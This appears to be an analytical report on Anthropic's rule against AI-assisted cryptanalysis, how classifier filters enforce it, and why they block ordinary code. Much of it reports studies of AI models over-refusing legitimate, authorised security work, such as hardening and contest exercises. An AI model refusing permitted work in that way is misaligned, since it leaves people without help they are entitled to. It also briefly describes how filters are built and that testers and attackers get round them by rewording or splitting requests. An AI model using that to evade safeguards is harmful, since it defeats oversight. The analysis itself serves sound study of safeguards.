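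"Develop" and "novel or improved" seem to refer to attacks that don't exist yet. A student could then presumably still ask how a published attack works, and a security tester could still run a length-extension attack on a website that computes `SHA-256(key + payload)`, because both attacks are already known. This is inferred from the wording, since the announcement doesn't discuss published attacks. The announcement also doesn't specify how large an improvement has to be to count. If an engineer rewrites a standard factoring program to run faster on graphics chips, the attack finishes sooner but the mathematics is unchanged, and it is unclear whether Anthropic would call that an improved method.

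"Widely used" isn't defined either. AES, RSA and the common elliptic curves clearly qualify. The OMA digest, the home-made authentication code in the smart-grid protocol OSGP, probably doesn't, although breaking it could have seriously affected the companies that relied on it.

The rule covers cryptography, which is broader than "encryption", the word most headlines used. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic bans Claude from developing new ways to break encryption*, describes the rule accurately, but the title could suggest that it concerns only secret messages. The rule would also cover new ways to forge HMAC tags, which would reveal no secrets, and new ways to forge the signatures on software updates.

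The second prohibition is on using Claude "to solve the mathematical problems its security relies on". These problems are factoring for RSA, the discrete logarithm for elliptic curves, and lattice problems for most post-quantum methods. The words "novel or improved" belong to the first prohibition and do not obviously apply to this one. Read literally, the clause forbids asking Claude for the prime factors of 2,021,027. Anthropic is very unlikely to have meant that, because its announcement says both changes are intended to prevent advances in methods of breaking cryptography that real systems use, and factoring such a small number does not advance those methods.

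This second clause also applies even if the user doesn't intend to break anything. A number theorist who wants a fast factoring algorithm purely for its mathematical interest would break the rule, as would a spy. The practical reason is that, without this clause, someone could remove every mention of encryption from a request, ask for a faster way to find prime factors, and then apply the answer to RSA.

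The safeguards cover research into new ways to break widely used cryptography. Anthropic gives three examples of what such research might attack: today's standard algorithms, their post-quantum replacements, and the design of secure communication protocols. The wording of the last example is ambiguous, but it probably refers to attacks on a protocol's design rather than to designing a protocol such as TLS, because the announcement later lists the design of new cryptography among the things that do not violate the policy.

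Even on that reading, protocols are hard to classify. A reviewer might find that a protocol performs its steps in an order that lets an attacker impersonate the server. This flaw resembles a bug, which customers are allowed to look for, because people can fix it by revising the specification. But it is also a new way to break a secure communication protocol, which customers are not allowed to look for. The announcement includes no test for telling the two apart when the error is in the specification rather than the code.

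Anthropic's own publications make good test cases, because each falls near an edge:

- HAWK is not in wide use, so the prohibition on breaking "widely used" cryptography would seem not to reach it. It is a candidate for the post-quantum standards, however, and the safeguards cover post-quantum replacements. A customer who tried to repeat the July research today should probably expect a block.
- No product uses seven-round AES, but attacks on it are a way of studying the full cipher, and that aim probably brings the work within the rule.
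- The lattice papers address the mathematical problems behind the new standards, though at sizes that no standard uses. The second prohibition mentions problems and says nothing about sizes, so this looks like the clearest of the three.

A university cryptographer might reasonably object that the company has forbidden customers to do the kind of work it published a few months earlier. The joint statement does not fully resolve this objection. In it, Anthropic and OpenAI defend their own testing as best practice because finding weaknesses early gives defenders time, and they promise safeguards to stop their models from helping with new attacks. They say these safeguards will apply to internal models as well as commercial ones, so some limits should bind their own staff too, but they do not say who would be exempt.

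### Which models, and how many sessions

The safeguards went live on 8 December on Claude Opus 5.5, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. The announcement does not list Anthropic's smaller models, Sonnet and Haiku. Since the Usage Policy change refers to Claude in general, a customer who used Haiku to search for a new attack on AES would presumably break the rule without encountering the new filter.

Anthropic says that requests caught by the safeguards will "soon" be labeled "cryptanalysis", so users could run into the safeguards before the label exists. The label should help users recognize mistakes. An engineer who sees it on a blocked request to repair a login system can guess that the filter mistook the repair for research, then reword the request or report the error. Anthropic asks people to report mistakes with the `/feedback` command in Claude Code, its programming tool. The announcement describes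 no equivalent for people who use Claude in other ways, and no way to appeal a blocked request.

Anthropic expects the safeguards to affect less than 0.006% of sessions on Opus, or fewer than 6 in 100,000. It made this forecast on launch day, and the figure covers only one of the three models. The figure combines blocked attempts to break cryptography with blocked permitted work, without separating the two. It is also an average over all Opus users, most of whom never use the model for cryptography.

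Anthropic's new safeguards on cryptanalysis apply to all customers, including members of its Cyber Verification Program. The program otherwise gives security professionals more room for legitimate work once they have shown who they are.

### What remains allowed

The announcement divides other work into activities that Anthropic does not intend to restrict and activities that don't violate the policy but that the safeguards may block anyway.

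| Prohibited | Stated to be allowed | Permitted but possibly blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Developing new or better ways to break widely used cryptography | Adding encryption to an app | Designing new cryptography |
| Solving the mathematical problems that its security depends on | Finding bugs in cryptography code | Number theory that overlaps with cryptography |
| | Replacing outdated cipher suites | Complexity theory that overlaps with cryptography |
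| | Fixing weak random seeds | |
| | Updating code to current best practice | |
| | Developing quantum algorithms unrelated to cryptography | |
| | Signed cookies (an inference; the text does not mention them) | |

(A cipher suite is the set of algorithms that a browser and server agree to use for a TLS connection. A random seed is the starting value from which a program generates keys and other unpredictable numbers. If the seed is just the time of day, an attacker can try every likely time and regenerate the keys.)

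Signed cookies belong in the middle column because they don't resemble anything in the first column. An engineer who signs a cookie applies HMAC, a method from 1997, to protect an account. The closest item Anthropic mentions is adding encryption to an app. HMAC is not encryption, but it would make little sense to allow one and forbid the other. Anthropic's text supports repairs to cookie code more directly. Replacing `SHA-256(key + payload)` with HMAC, or `==` with `compare_digest`, counts as updating code to current best practice, and looking for such mistakes counts as finding bugs in cryptography code.

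Most of the sample requests from the comparison of cryptographic jobs are easy to classify. Encrypting nightly backups is allowed, as is checking whether a function could accept a signature it should reject. Writing a Python verifier for ML-DSA isn't on Anthropic's list, but it follows a published standard, so the reasoning about cookies applies here too. A new method for two hospitals to count shared patients privately would be permitted, but the safeguards might block it. Only the request for a faster attack on seven-round AES looks like something Anthropic intended to block.

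The migration that the NSA wants should also be allowed, since most of it consists of replacing old algorithms with standard new ones. The safeguards arrived in the same week that eight large companies told everyone to start migrating, so unusually many engineers will be asking AI models about elliptic curves, key sizes and the weaknesses of RSA in order to replace the old algorithms.

Anthropic states only an aim when it says the changes "aren't intended" to restrict the activities in the middle column and that customers "should" still be able to fix flaws. It separately warns that the safeguards may flag permitted work by mistake. That warning isn't limited to mathematicians, so it applies to the middle column too.

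The subjects in the right-hand column pose a different problem. Anthropic knows in advance that they are likely to be affected, because the permitted and forbidden work look alike. On design, Altman pointed out in remarks quoted by Mowshowitz that the attacks people find while testing a new algorithm can probably be used against older ones. A filter that let through every request for help with a new design would therefore let through a good deal of cryptanalysis. Number theory poses a problem for the rule as well as the filter, because a new factoring algorithm is both number theory and a solution to one of the forbidden problems. The announcement doesn't say how close a mathematician may come to such an algorithm.

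### Did the government ask for the rule?

Anthropic says it made the change because the mathematical abilities of advanced models are accelerating. It had also promised such safeguards three days earlier in the joint statement. The companies say they consulted closely with the government before the statement about what to disclose and when.

Sources told Reuters, in a report carried by Geo News, that the NSA had shared draft rules with AI companies, including steps to limit commercial users' ability to find weaknesses in cryptographic algorithms. Anthropic's rule limits the same ability, but Anthropic does not present it as a government requirement, and Reuters could not determine whether the NSA's proposals would become formal requirements. No public evidence shows whether the company acted on the draft, acted ahead of it, or had its own reasons.

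### OpenAI, Google and other developers

OpenAI and Anthropic said in a joint statement that they are increasing safeguards to prevent their models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. That sentence is OpenAI's public position on its customers' use of cryptanalysis. When Reuters asked OpenAI about restrictions, the company referred the agency to the statement and declined to comment further.

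Like Anthropic's first prohibition, the sentence covers new attacks on widely used methods, but it has no equivalent of the second, which covers solving the underlying mathematical problems. It doesn't specify which models are affected, when the safeguards take effect, or what work remains allowed. As of 9 December, OpenAI does not appear to have published anything more detailed. An engineer whose request about cookie signing fails in ChatGPT therefore has no detailed policy to check it against, and cannot easily tell whether a new cryptography filter stopped it.

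Google signed the eight-company appeal for migration and is speeding up its own, and Reuters' sources say it stopped its internal research. Customers can't tell from this what Google's Gemini models will refuse. No large developer except Anthropic appears to have published a detailed rule on cryptanalysis.

Microsoft has asked for legislation instead. On the day Anthropic announced its rule, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said that breaking encryption with AI should be "off limits to private parties", according to *Anthropic restricts Claude's cryptography work as concerns mount over AI's rapid development* (2026), an Associated Press report published by AsiaOne. His proposal did not change Microsoft's own products.

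## Why does a filter for a broad topic catch ordinary code?

An engineer fixing a login page and a researcher looking for a new attack on AES use many of the same words, so a filter that matches on vocabulary will block both. Better filters classify requests by what the user wants done, but they still make mistakes. Because very few people attempt prohibited work, most blocked requests can be harmless even when the filter's error rate is tiny.

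### From a written rule to a filter

Anthropic hasn't described how it built the software that enforces its December rule, but it has published its methods for enforcing earlier rules. According to Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025), the company's policies influence how it trains Claude, which learns to decline certain requests. Anthropic also checks conversations as they happen with automated filters called classifiers, which are Claude models each instructed or further trained to detect one kind of violation.

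Training a classifier takes a large number of labelled examples. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) explain in *Constitutional Classifiers* how they produced them for a filter against chemical weapons. They wrote lists of harmful and harmless kinds of content. They then had an AI model without safety training write requests and answers of each kind, and paraphrased and translated these for variety. They used the results to train one classifier for requests and another for answers. The answer classifier updates its score with every token (a word or piece of a word), and the system cuts the answer off if the score passes a set threshold.

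A cryptography version might have "find a faster attack on AES" on the harmful list and "replace `==` with `compare_digest`" on the harmless one. When Sharma and colleagues left out the examples generated from their harmless list, the classifiers became much worse at catching attempts to get round the filter, because they had learned the boundary less accurately. If nobody lists signed cookies, the classifier has to extrapolate from its other examples.

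A filter for another topic can also catch cryptography. The chemical-weapons classifier had instructions to flag any conversation in which the user tries to teach the model a cipher or other encryption, whatever the content. The rule had a purpose, because people do use ciphers to hide forbidden requests. But applied literally, it would also flag a conversation in which a child explains a simple letter-substitution code and asks for a reply in it.

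### Refusals and blocks

A model refuses a request by writing an ordinary reply. It may offer to do part of the work, and the user can respond with an explanation. A classifier is separate software that can block an answer even if the model would have given it.

Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, a guide for developers, uses "refusal" for both a filter's block and the model's own refusal, but a program can tell them apart. A block arrives with a `stop_reason` field set to `refusal` and details that can include a category such as "cyber", while the model's own refusal is plain text. Blocks continue until the developer removes or rewords the part of the conversation that triggered them, or clears the conversation entirely. Sending the same request to the same model usually fails again, so Anthropic recommends trying another Claude model.

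An engineer's request has to get past both the model and the classifiers. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* page says that even approved security professionals may meet "model refusals and classifier blocks" during allowed work. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes how, for biology, the company trains the model's refusals separately from its classifiers so that the two don't share weaknesses. This makes it harder for a dangerous request to slip past both, but it also gives a harmless request two different chances to fail. When Sharma and colleagues ran 1,000 chemistry-related chats through their system, the model refused 3.6% and the classifiers blocked another 3.4%.

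A filter can check a conversation's topic without blocking anything. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI uses a fast classifier to pick out conversations about cybersecurity or biology, and a slower reasoning model then decides whether the answer is dangerous enough to stop. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) tested a similar arrangement at Anthropic that sent about 10% of traffic to the slower check. A later version of the system ultimately flagged only 0.05% of real traffic. When the fast classifier wrongly flags a conversation in such an arrangement, it only adds some computing time. The topic becomes a problem for ordinary code when it alone decides the outcome, or when the slower check gives it too much weight.

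### Shared vocabulary

Here is the part of a login system that checks the tag on a cookie:

```
# compare_digest prevents a timing attack on the session token
if not hmac.compare_digest(tag, expected_tag):
    raise BadSignature("forged cookie")
```

These three lines protect customers' accounts, but they contain the words "attack", "token", "signature" and "forged". Someone trying to forge HMAC tags by a new method, which Anthropic prohibits, would use the same words.

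Some of the words that a cryptography filter looks for have other meanings in ordinary code. Databases have primary keys. A function's signature is the list of inputs it accepts. In a game, `attack()` might make a character swing a sword, and in many programming languages `break` ends a loop. A request for a faster way to find the prime factors of a 925-digit number contains none of these words, but the ban covers it.

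If "forged" and "attack" appear mostly in the harmful examples used to train a classifier, it can learn to react to those words regardless of the request's purpose. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a report on a filter from the company Astroware AI, calls this the keyword shortcut. The filter's developers wrote a harmless counterpart for each narrow type of harmful request, with the same topic and vocabulary but a different aim. For example, "accelerant" and "pour pattern" appear both in requests for help with arson and in questions from fire investigators. Harmless examples close to the boundary with harmful requests make up 48% of the training data, a larger share than the harmful examples.

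In cryptography, "check whether this signature is valid" is an ordinary request, while "find a way to make a valid signature without the private key" might be harmful. But a bug hunter might reasonably make the second request about one company's faulty program, and the words alone don't show whether the weakness is in that program or in the signature method that everyone uses.

Coding agents make the problem worse because they read much more than the user types. Suppose an engineer writes "fix the failing login test". The agent opens the test, then the module that signs cookies, then a settings file containing `SECRET_KEY`. It may also read a list of the project's software packages with their SHA-256 digests, and a history of security fixes. The conversation now contains a lot of text related to cryptography, even though the engineer never mentioned it.

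Whether this causes a block depends on how the classifier uses the context. Cunningham and colleagues had their classifier read each answer together with the request, because some dangerous answers look harmless on their own. That context could show that a suspicious function belongs to a login system, but it could also push a borderline conversation over the threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published before the company released GPT-6 Astra, warned that safety checks might interrupt work that does not seem directly related to cybersecurity. Claude users have complained of similar interruptions. *Claude Code blocked your legitimate work as a "cyber" policy violation?*, an unofficial page updated in June 2026, lists blocks during firmware installation and routine system audits, though such complaints can't show how common the problem is.

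### Ten prohibited sessions in ten million

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose 200,000 of 10 million sessions with an AI model involve cryptography in some way, and in 10 of those 200,000 the user is attempting prohibited research.

A topic ban that works perfectly blocks all 200,000 sessions to stop 10. Only one block in 20,000 is of any use.

Now suppose the company replaces the ban with a narrow classifier that catches 90% of prohibited sessions and wrongly flags 0.005% of the others:

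```
prohibited sessions caught:    90%    of        10  =    9
permitted sessions blocked:    0.005% of 9,999,990  =  500 (rounded)
total blocked                                       =  509
```

The classifier blocks about one session for every 400 blocked under the ban, which is a huge improvement for engineers, but 98% of its blocks are still mistakes. It is right about 99.995% of permitted sessions, but there are so many of them that its errors far outnumber its nine correct catches. Statisticians call this the base-rate problem. Catching the tenth prohibited session would hardly change the proportion. For even half the blocks to be correct, the classifier could make only nine mistakes in all 10 million sessions, or about one in 1.1 million.

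Ordinary tests are too small to establish an error rate that low. Anthropic reported that a classifier for nuclear-weapons questions caught 94.8% of them and had no false positives in a preliminary test, but the test used only hundreds of synthetic prompts. A filter that wrongly flags 1% of harmless prompts has about a one-in-twenty chance of making no errors on 300 of them. At that rate, it would wrongly flag 100,000 of 10 million harmless sessions.

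The choice of test prompts matters just as much. The smaller version of HaloGuard wrongly flags 4.3% of safe prompts on average across seven public tests. At that rate it would block 430,000 of our sessions, more than twice as many as the topic ban. In practice its error rate would almost certainly be lower, because these tests contain far more sensitive and borderline prompts than everyday traffic.

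### What 0.006% could mean

Anthropic forecast that less than 0.006% of Opus sessions would be blocked, which is fewer than 600 of the 10 million in the example above. That figure includes correct blocks, so it isn't a false-positive rate. Suppose 600 sessions were blocked. If only 10 of the 10 million sessions involved prohibited research, at least 590 of the blocked sessions would be permitted work. If 300 did, half the blocks could be correct.

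The effect on any one person also depends on which sessions are blocked, even when the overall block rate stays at 0.006%. If all 600 blocks were spread evenly over the 200,000 sessions that touch cryptography, they would affect 0.3% of them. An engineer with one such session every working day would be blocked about once every sixteen months, which is annoying but tolerable. If instead 1,000 of the sessions were cryptography research, mostly the permitted kind, and all 600 blocks were among them, 60% of the researchers' sessions would be blocked and the engineer would never notice the filter.

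The real distribution is probably in between, but closer to the researchers' end, because Anthropic has warned that it may block some permitted design work and mathematics. Researchers would learn much more from a rate for that work alone than from the overall figure.

Sharma and colleagues found that their chemical-weapons filter disproportionately blocked chats about chemistry. It added 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate on a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations, but blocked a further 3.4% of chemistry chats, about nine times the increase. It also wrongly flagged 26% of the questions in a difficult chemistry test, against 1.5% in an easier one. The researchers attributed this to the classifier's limited understanding of advanced chemistry, and found that larger classifiers generally did better. These results date from January 2025, so the exact rates are a poor guide to current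 filters. The pattern should still worry cryptographers, because expert work is the hardest for a classifier to understand and the most similar to what it is meant to stop.

### Long agent sessions

A person who asks one question gives a filter one or two opportunities to make a mistake. A coding agent may work through hundreds of steps, with a check at each. If the chance of a wrongful block at each check is q, and the checks are independent, the chance of at least one block in n checks is:

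```
1 - (1 - q)^n
```

The chance of passing one check is 1 − q, so the chance of passing all n checks is (1 − q)ⁿ. With an illustrative q of 0.1%, the chance of at least one wrongful block is one in a thousand for a single check, about 18% over 200 checks, and 63% over 1,000.

Anthropic's 0.006% applies to whole sessions, so it can't be used as q in this formula. If each session had 200 independent checks, 0.006% would correspond to a q of only about 0.00003%. A q of 0.1% is therefore far too high for the average Opus session, though it might be realistic for an agent working in a repository full of cryptographic code.

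Real checks aren't independent, either. Much of the conversation stays the same from one step to the next, so code that passes at step 10 will probably pass at step 11. In the extreme case where all 200 checks give the same result, the chance of a block stays at 0.1%. The risk also varies between projects. If one session in ten has a q of 1% and the other nine have no risk, the average q is still 0.1%, but the risky sessions have an 87% chance of a block, and the chance over all sessions falls to about 9%. The 18% is therefore more useful as a warning about how quickly small errors can add up than as a forecast.

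After a block, the text that triggered it remains in the conversation and can trigger another, so Anthropic tells developers to reset the context before continuing. In Managed Agents, Anthropic's service for running agents, the blocked turn ends and the session goes idle.

Filter designers face a similar problem within a single answer, because a classifier that scores every token has thousands of chances to raise a false alarm. Cunningham and colleagues trained one of their classifiers on the average score over several neighbouring tokens, so that one odd token would not get the whole answer flagged. An agent's filter could perhaps do something similar across steps, though waiting for more evidence would also give a prohibited task longer to run.

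### The cost of a looser filter

A company can reduce mistaken blocks by raising the score at which its classifier acts, but it will then miss more prohibited requests. Extending the invented example shows the trade-off:

| Filter | Prohibited sessions caught | Prohibited sessions missed | Permitted sessions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic ban | 10 | 0 | 199,990 |
| Narrow classifier | 9 | 1 | 500 |
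| Looser classifier | 6 | 4 | 100 |

The narrow classifier blocks 400 more permitted sessions than the looser one and stops three more prohibited ones, or about 133 mistakes for each extra catch. That tradeoff seems reasonable if a prohibited session has any real chance of producing a new attack. The ban stops one more prohibited session than the narrow classifier and blocks another 199,490 permitted ones.

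Interrupting 200,000 programming sessions could still be justified in principle, because it is a small loss compared with a practical attack on the elliptic curves used in TLS, which would endanger much of the web's traffic. Whether it is justified depends mainly on how likely one missed session is to produce such an attack. Anthropic's July attack on HAWK took a model about 60 hours, so a filter would probably have had many chances to interrupt it. If each check had only a 5% chance of recognising the project, 200 independent checks would catch it more than 99.9% of the time. But an attacker can divide the work into innocent-looking pieces and reuse any wording that gets through, so these checks aren't independent, just as the engineer's aren't.

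Companies sometimes deliberately block requests that are probably harmless so that their filters miss fewer dangerous ones. Anthropic calls this a "safety margin", and it set a wider one for the cybersecurity filter on Fable 5, an earlier model, than it had for previous models. It classed testing protocols such as TLS for research as low-risk, but still blocked a large fraction of requests in that class. Secure coding and debugging were supposed to pass, and Anthropic described any blocks there as likely false positives. It hasn't said how wide the margin is for the new cryptanalysis filter.

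A filter can interfere with more harmless work and still miss harmful requests. OpenAI says its safeguards for GPT-5.6 Sol block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful cyber activity as those on earlier models, but add friction for harmless users. Yet its monitoring system for the GPT-5.6 models caught only 80.6% of a deliberately difficult set of high-risk cyber examples. Testers from the UK's AI Security Institute also found ways to get round the cyber safeguards, often within hours. OpenAI worked to block the methods they reported, but the institute expected more testing to find similar ones.

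The zero beside the topic ban in the table is therefore too favorable to the ban. A real ban would need a classifier to decide which sessions concern cryptography. The classifier might miss someone who asked only for a faster way to factor large numbers, but it would still block the engineer with the signed cookie.

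## How often do AI models refuse legitimate security work?

Published refusal rates for legitimate security work range from 0% to 100%, depending mainly on the model and the task. Current models almost never refuse an ordinary bug fix, but some refuse every exercise in breaking into a practice system. No published study appears to have measured how often they refuse routine cryptographic code, such as signing a cookie or hashing a password, so any figure for that is a guess based on similar work.

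### A student cyber defence competition

The most detailed study, *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026), analysed 2,390 conversations from the US National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, where teams of students keep a network running while professionals try to break in. Each conversation had one request from a defender and one answer from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o or Llama 3.3 70B, which anyone can download. The organisers had authorised the whole exercise, so the researchers treated every refusal as a mistake.

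The study counted an answer as a refusal if it contained any of a set of phrases such as "I'm unable to" and "against my guidelines". It counted a request as containing offensive terminology if it had any of eleven words, including "exploit", "payload", "shell" and "crack", and as stating authorisation if it had a phrase such as "blue team" (the defending side), "authorized" or "our network".

| Requests | Share refused |
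|---|---|
| All 2,390 | 12.2% |
| With an offensive term | 30.5% |
| Without an offensive term | 11.2% |
| With a statement of authorisation | 21.8% |
| Without a statement of authorisation | 11.6% |
| System hardening | 43.8% |
| Malware analysis | 34.3% |
| Vulnerability assessment | 22.7% |
| Incident response | 18.9% |
| Log analysis | 0% |

Claude refused 19.5% of its requests, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama 6.6%.

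System hardening means changing a computer's settings to leave an attacker fewer ways in. Its row is the most worrying for ordinary engineers, because hardening includes routine work such as turning off an old version of TLS. Log analysis is defensive work too, but people can ask for help searching a log without mentioning attacks.

The result on authorisation is odd because telling a model that you have permission should make it less likely to refuse. Campbell and colleagues suggest that the statement may draw attention to how sensitive the request is, or that models have learned to treat it as a warning sign because attackers make the same claim. When the researchers rewrote the refused requests without the statement, the refusal rate for that group fell from 21.8% to 13.7%.

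That experiment is weaker than it looks, partly because the researchers report no comparison with resending the refused requests unchanged. Models don't always answer the same request in the same way, so some of those requests would probably have succeeded on a second try. The rewrite in their example also contains nearly as much justification as the original. A student wants a "sprayer", a program that tries default passwords on every web app on a network. The original says it is for a competition try-out, to train "our cyber athletes", and the rewrite says it is for a cybersecurity challenge, to "enhance our skills".

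A smaller experiment found a similar effect, but only in some models. *Saying "for AI safety research" made models refuse more* describes 100 prompts that asked a model to turn a harmful question into a safe one. Adding "for AI safety research" increased refusals by Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, while the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet did the task anyway.

The highest refusal rate in the competition study was 50%, for requests that contained both an offensive term and a statement of authorisation. Judging from the published percentages, there were only about ten such requests, so the figure is weak evidence.

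### More than a list of words

A simple keyword rule based on the eleven offensive terms would not explain most of the refusals. The terms nearly tripled the refusal rate, but the same percentages imply that only about 120 of the 2,390 requests contained any of them, and that fewer than 40 of the 291 refusals were of those requests.

Campbell and colleagues tested the keyword explanation by training classifiers to predict which requests the models would refuse. They measured each classifier by its AUC, the chance that it gives a randomly chosen refused request a higher score than a randomly chosen answered one. Random guessing has an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect classifier has an AUC of 1.

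A classifier that knew only whether a request contained offensive terms or a statement of authorisation scored 0.572, while one that used embeddings scored 0.827. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, calculated so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. Refused requests also tended to have similar embeddings. Among the ten nearest neighbours of a refused request, 32.7% were also refusals, compared with 12.3% for an answered request.

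The models therefore seem to have reacted to something broader than the eleven words, probably a general resemblance to harmful requests. One of the paper's examples, "how does this persistence mechanism work?", is a question about how a piece of malware survives a restart. It contains none of the eleven words but is close in meaning to a request for help writing malware.

This is stronger evidence against one short word list as an explanation for refusals than against vocabulary in general. The list leaves out "malware", "hack" and "password", and embeddings reflect a text's words as well as its meaning. Even so, deleting "attack" from a code comment is not a reliable way to get a request through.

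### Old models and a loose definition

All three models date from 2024, and several generations have replaced them since. The 12.2% figure comes from testing those models in one competition and can't be used to estimate how a current coding agent would behave.

The definition of a refusal was also loose enough to include vague answers that avoided useful detail. The list of phrases included "could be used for", which appears in plenty of helpful technical writing, such as an explanation that a command could be used for listing open ports.

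Three of the researchers checked the phrase search by reading 200 answers. They judged 35% of them to be refusals, whereas the search had flagged 50%, and they concluded that their published rates are upper bounds. That conclusion is doubtful because the sample wasn't typical of the full set, where the search flagged only 12.2% of answers. Based on the reported agreement, about 35 of the 100 flagged answers in the sample were not refusals, while 5 of the 100 unflagged ones were. The full set has about seven times as many unflagged answers as flagged ones, so if both error rates hold there, the errors roughly cancel and the overall rate stays near 12%. The rates for smaller groups of requests are less certain.

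None of the study's eight task categories is cryptography. Most requests that mention passwords, hashes or Kerberos (a login protocol for company networks) count as credential management. That would put a student resetting a stolen password in the same category as one writing password-hashing code.

### Benchmarks for newer models

Researchers also measure over-refusal, the refusal of legitimate requests, with collections of harmless prompts that look harmful. In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, Jordan (2026) sent 7,664 prompts from ten public collections to six models. Most of the prompts were harmless and covered many subjects besides security. The models refused between 0.4% and 2.8% of the prompts from XSTest, an older collection, and between 15.2% and 45.2% of those from FalseReject, a newer and harder one.

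Those percentages count only refusals that a model wrote itself. For Claude Opus 5, Jordan also counted the prompts that Anthropic's separate filter stopped. The model refused 790 prompts and the filter stopped another 794, of which 517 came from collections labelled harmless. Counting only the model's own refusals would have missed about half of the blocked or refused prompts. Filters stopped far fewer prompts to the other models. GPT-5.6 Sol had 146 such blocks, and two of the smaller models had none.

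Jordan's results also show that phrase searches like the one in the competition study can miscount refusals. A search for standard refusal phrases gave GPT-5 mini a refusal rate of 32.8%, but two AI judges who read the whole answers put it at 20.9%, because the model often opens with a refusal phrase and then answers. The search undercounted refusals for Opus 5, giving a rate of 7.0% compared with the judges' 11.5%.

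Two collections of test requests focus on security, and *PurpCode* (2025) reports results on both. The first, part of Meta's CyberSecEval, has 750 harmless requests for code that a model might mistake for an attack. Claude Sonnet 4 answered 96.1% of them, OpenAI's o4-mini 92.5% and the open model Qwen3-32B 77.5%.

The second, XSCode, is closer to everyday engineering. It has 589 short programming requests built around terms from a catalogue of software weaknesses. A model gets credit for a request only if it answers and the answer is secure. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 84.7%, and the missing 15.3% could be refusals, insecure code or a mixture of the two.

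Ordinary programming tasks produce far fewer refusals. *SkillShield* (2026) tested six models on 731 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, a software engineering benchmark, under each of five existing defences against misuse. No model refused any task on safety grounds.

The paper's own defence, a set of security instructions added to the prompt, caused some refusals. Instructions that named specific command patterns had almost no effect on harmless tasks. Broader principles, drawn from records of earlier failures, caused more refusals. In the worst case, Qwen3 refused 16.3% of ordinary tasks, compared with 0.27% under the narrower instructions. A developer can evidently make a model refuse more harmless coding tasks just by wording a rule too broadly.

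### Agents at work

The SWE-Bench Pro test sent each task as a single message, whereas a coding agent reads files and runs commands for a long time. *Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve agents on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1, a benchmark of command-line work. It mainly studied how agents cope with restricted computers, but it also recorded every time a provider's safety system intervened.

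Seven of the twelve agents had no runs blocked. For the other five, on unrestricted computers, blocks caused 18 of 1,335 runs to fail, or 1.3%. Across all conditions, 98 runs triggered a block, and all of them came from 16 tasks. The most affected task, `vulnerable-secret`, had 18 blocked runs, and a protein-design task had 12.

One of the four most affected tasks, with nine blocks, was differential cryptanalysis of FEAL, a 1980s cipher that researchers broke long ago. Nobody relies on FEAL today, so this textbook exercise would probably fall outside the December ban on attacking "widely used" cryptography. Setting up a code server with password logins and an HTTPS page is closer to an engineer's normal work, and that task was not among the four. OpenAI's filter was also inconsistent, stopping some attempts at a task and letting identical ones through.

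Counting error messages can badly understate how often a filter acts. When Anthropic's filter flagged a request to Claude Fable 5, the system passed it to the older Claude Opus 4.8 without the agent noticing. Davidovich and colleagues found at least one such substitution in 27.6% of Fable 5's 801 runs. Only seven of those runs ended with a visible block.

How often models refuse depends heavily on the type of security work. In *Beyond Success Rate*, Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026) gave the same models two kinds of task. In the defensive task, the model searched a fictional company's logs to work out how an intruder had got in. The offensive task used Cybench, a set of contest challenges in which the model breaks into practice systems or solves puzzles, including some in cryptography.

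| Model | Refusals in 93 defensive runs | Refusals in 117 offensive runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2 | 5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 5 | 117 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0 | 7 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0 | 10 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0 | 39 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 106 |

In every contest run, Fable 5 refused before using any tools. The low refusal numbers for log investigation fit the competition study, where the models never refused log analysis.

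Fable 5's provider may have intended some of the model's 117 refusals. The contests are legal and students learn from them, but they teach an attacker's skills. OpenAI openly restricts such work for users it hasn't verified. After Kassianik and colleagues' account passed the company's first level of verification, GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate on the contests rose from 9.4% to 87.2%. The researchers caution that other things may have changed between the two sets of runs, but the increase is so large that verification probably accounts for most of it.

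*RefusalBench* (2026) covers biology, another restricted field. Three models refused more than half of the prompts written to be legitimate research requests. GPT-5.5 refused 57.9% of these harmless prompts but only 51.9% of the borderline ones. A model judging risk would refuse a larger share of the borderline requests, so something else about the prompts, perhaps their subject, must have driven many of its refusals.

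### What users report

Benchmarks can miss problems that appear only in real projects, and Claude's users reported a lot of these in 2026. Many complained about Claude Opus 4.7 in April, after Anthropic released it with stricter filters. SC Media, summarising a report in The Register, counted more than 30 complaints that month about Claude Code blocking seemingly harmless material, including ordinary software discussions and prompts in Russian.

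Some of the reported blocks were on trivial requests. A post on the forum of the programming tool Cursor, *Claude opus 4.7* (2026), lists blocks on requests to change a flag from true to false and to write "Hello, world!". Something in the files or instructions that Cursor sent with the "Hello, world!" request probably triggered the security filter, but the post doesn't show them.

Cursor's reply in another thread, *Opus 4.7 is unusable. every request blocked by anthropic usage policy*, is stronger evidence. Cursor blamed Anthropic's filter and said there had also been many false positives on other users' legitimate code. Cursor had an obvious interest in blaming someone else, but it sees far more requests than any one customer does.

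The security writer Graham Helton asked Claude Code to look for interesting patterns in the new settings for git hooks, which are scripts that run automatically when a programmer saves or shares code. He received an error message about "violative cyber content", which he published in *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* (Helton, 2026). Attackers can abuse such scripts, so the filter's mistake is understandable.

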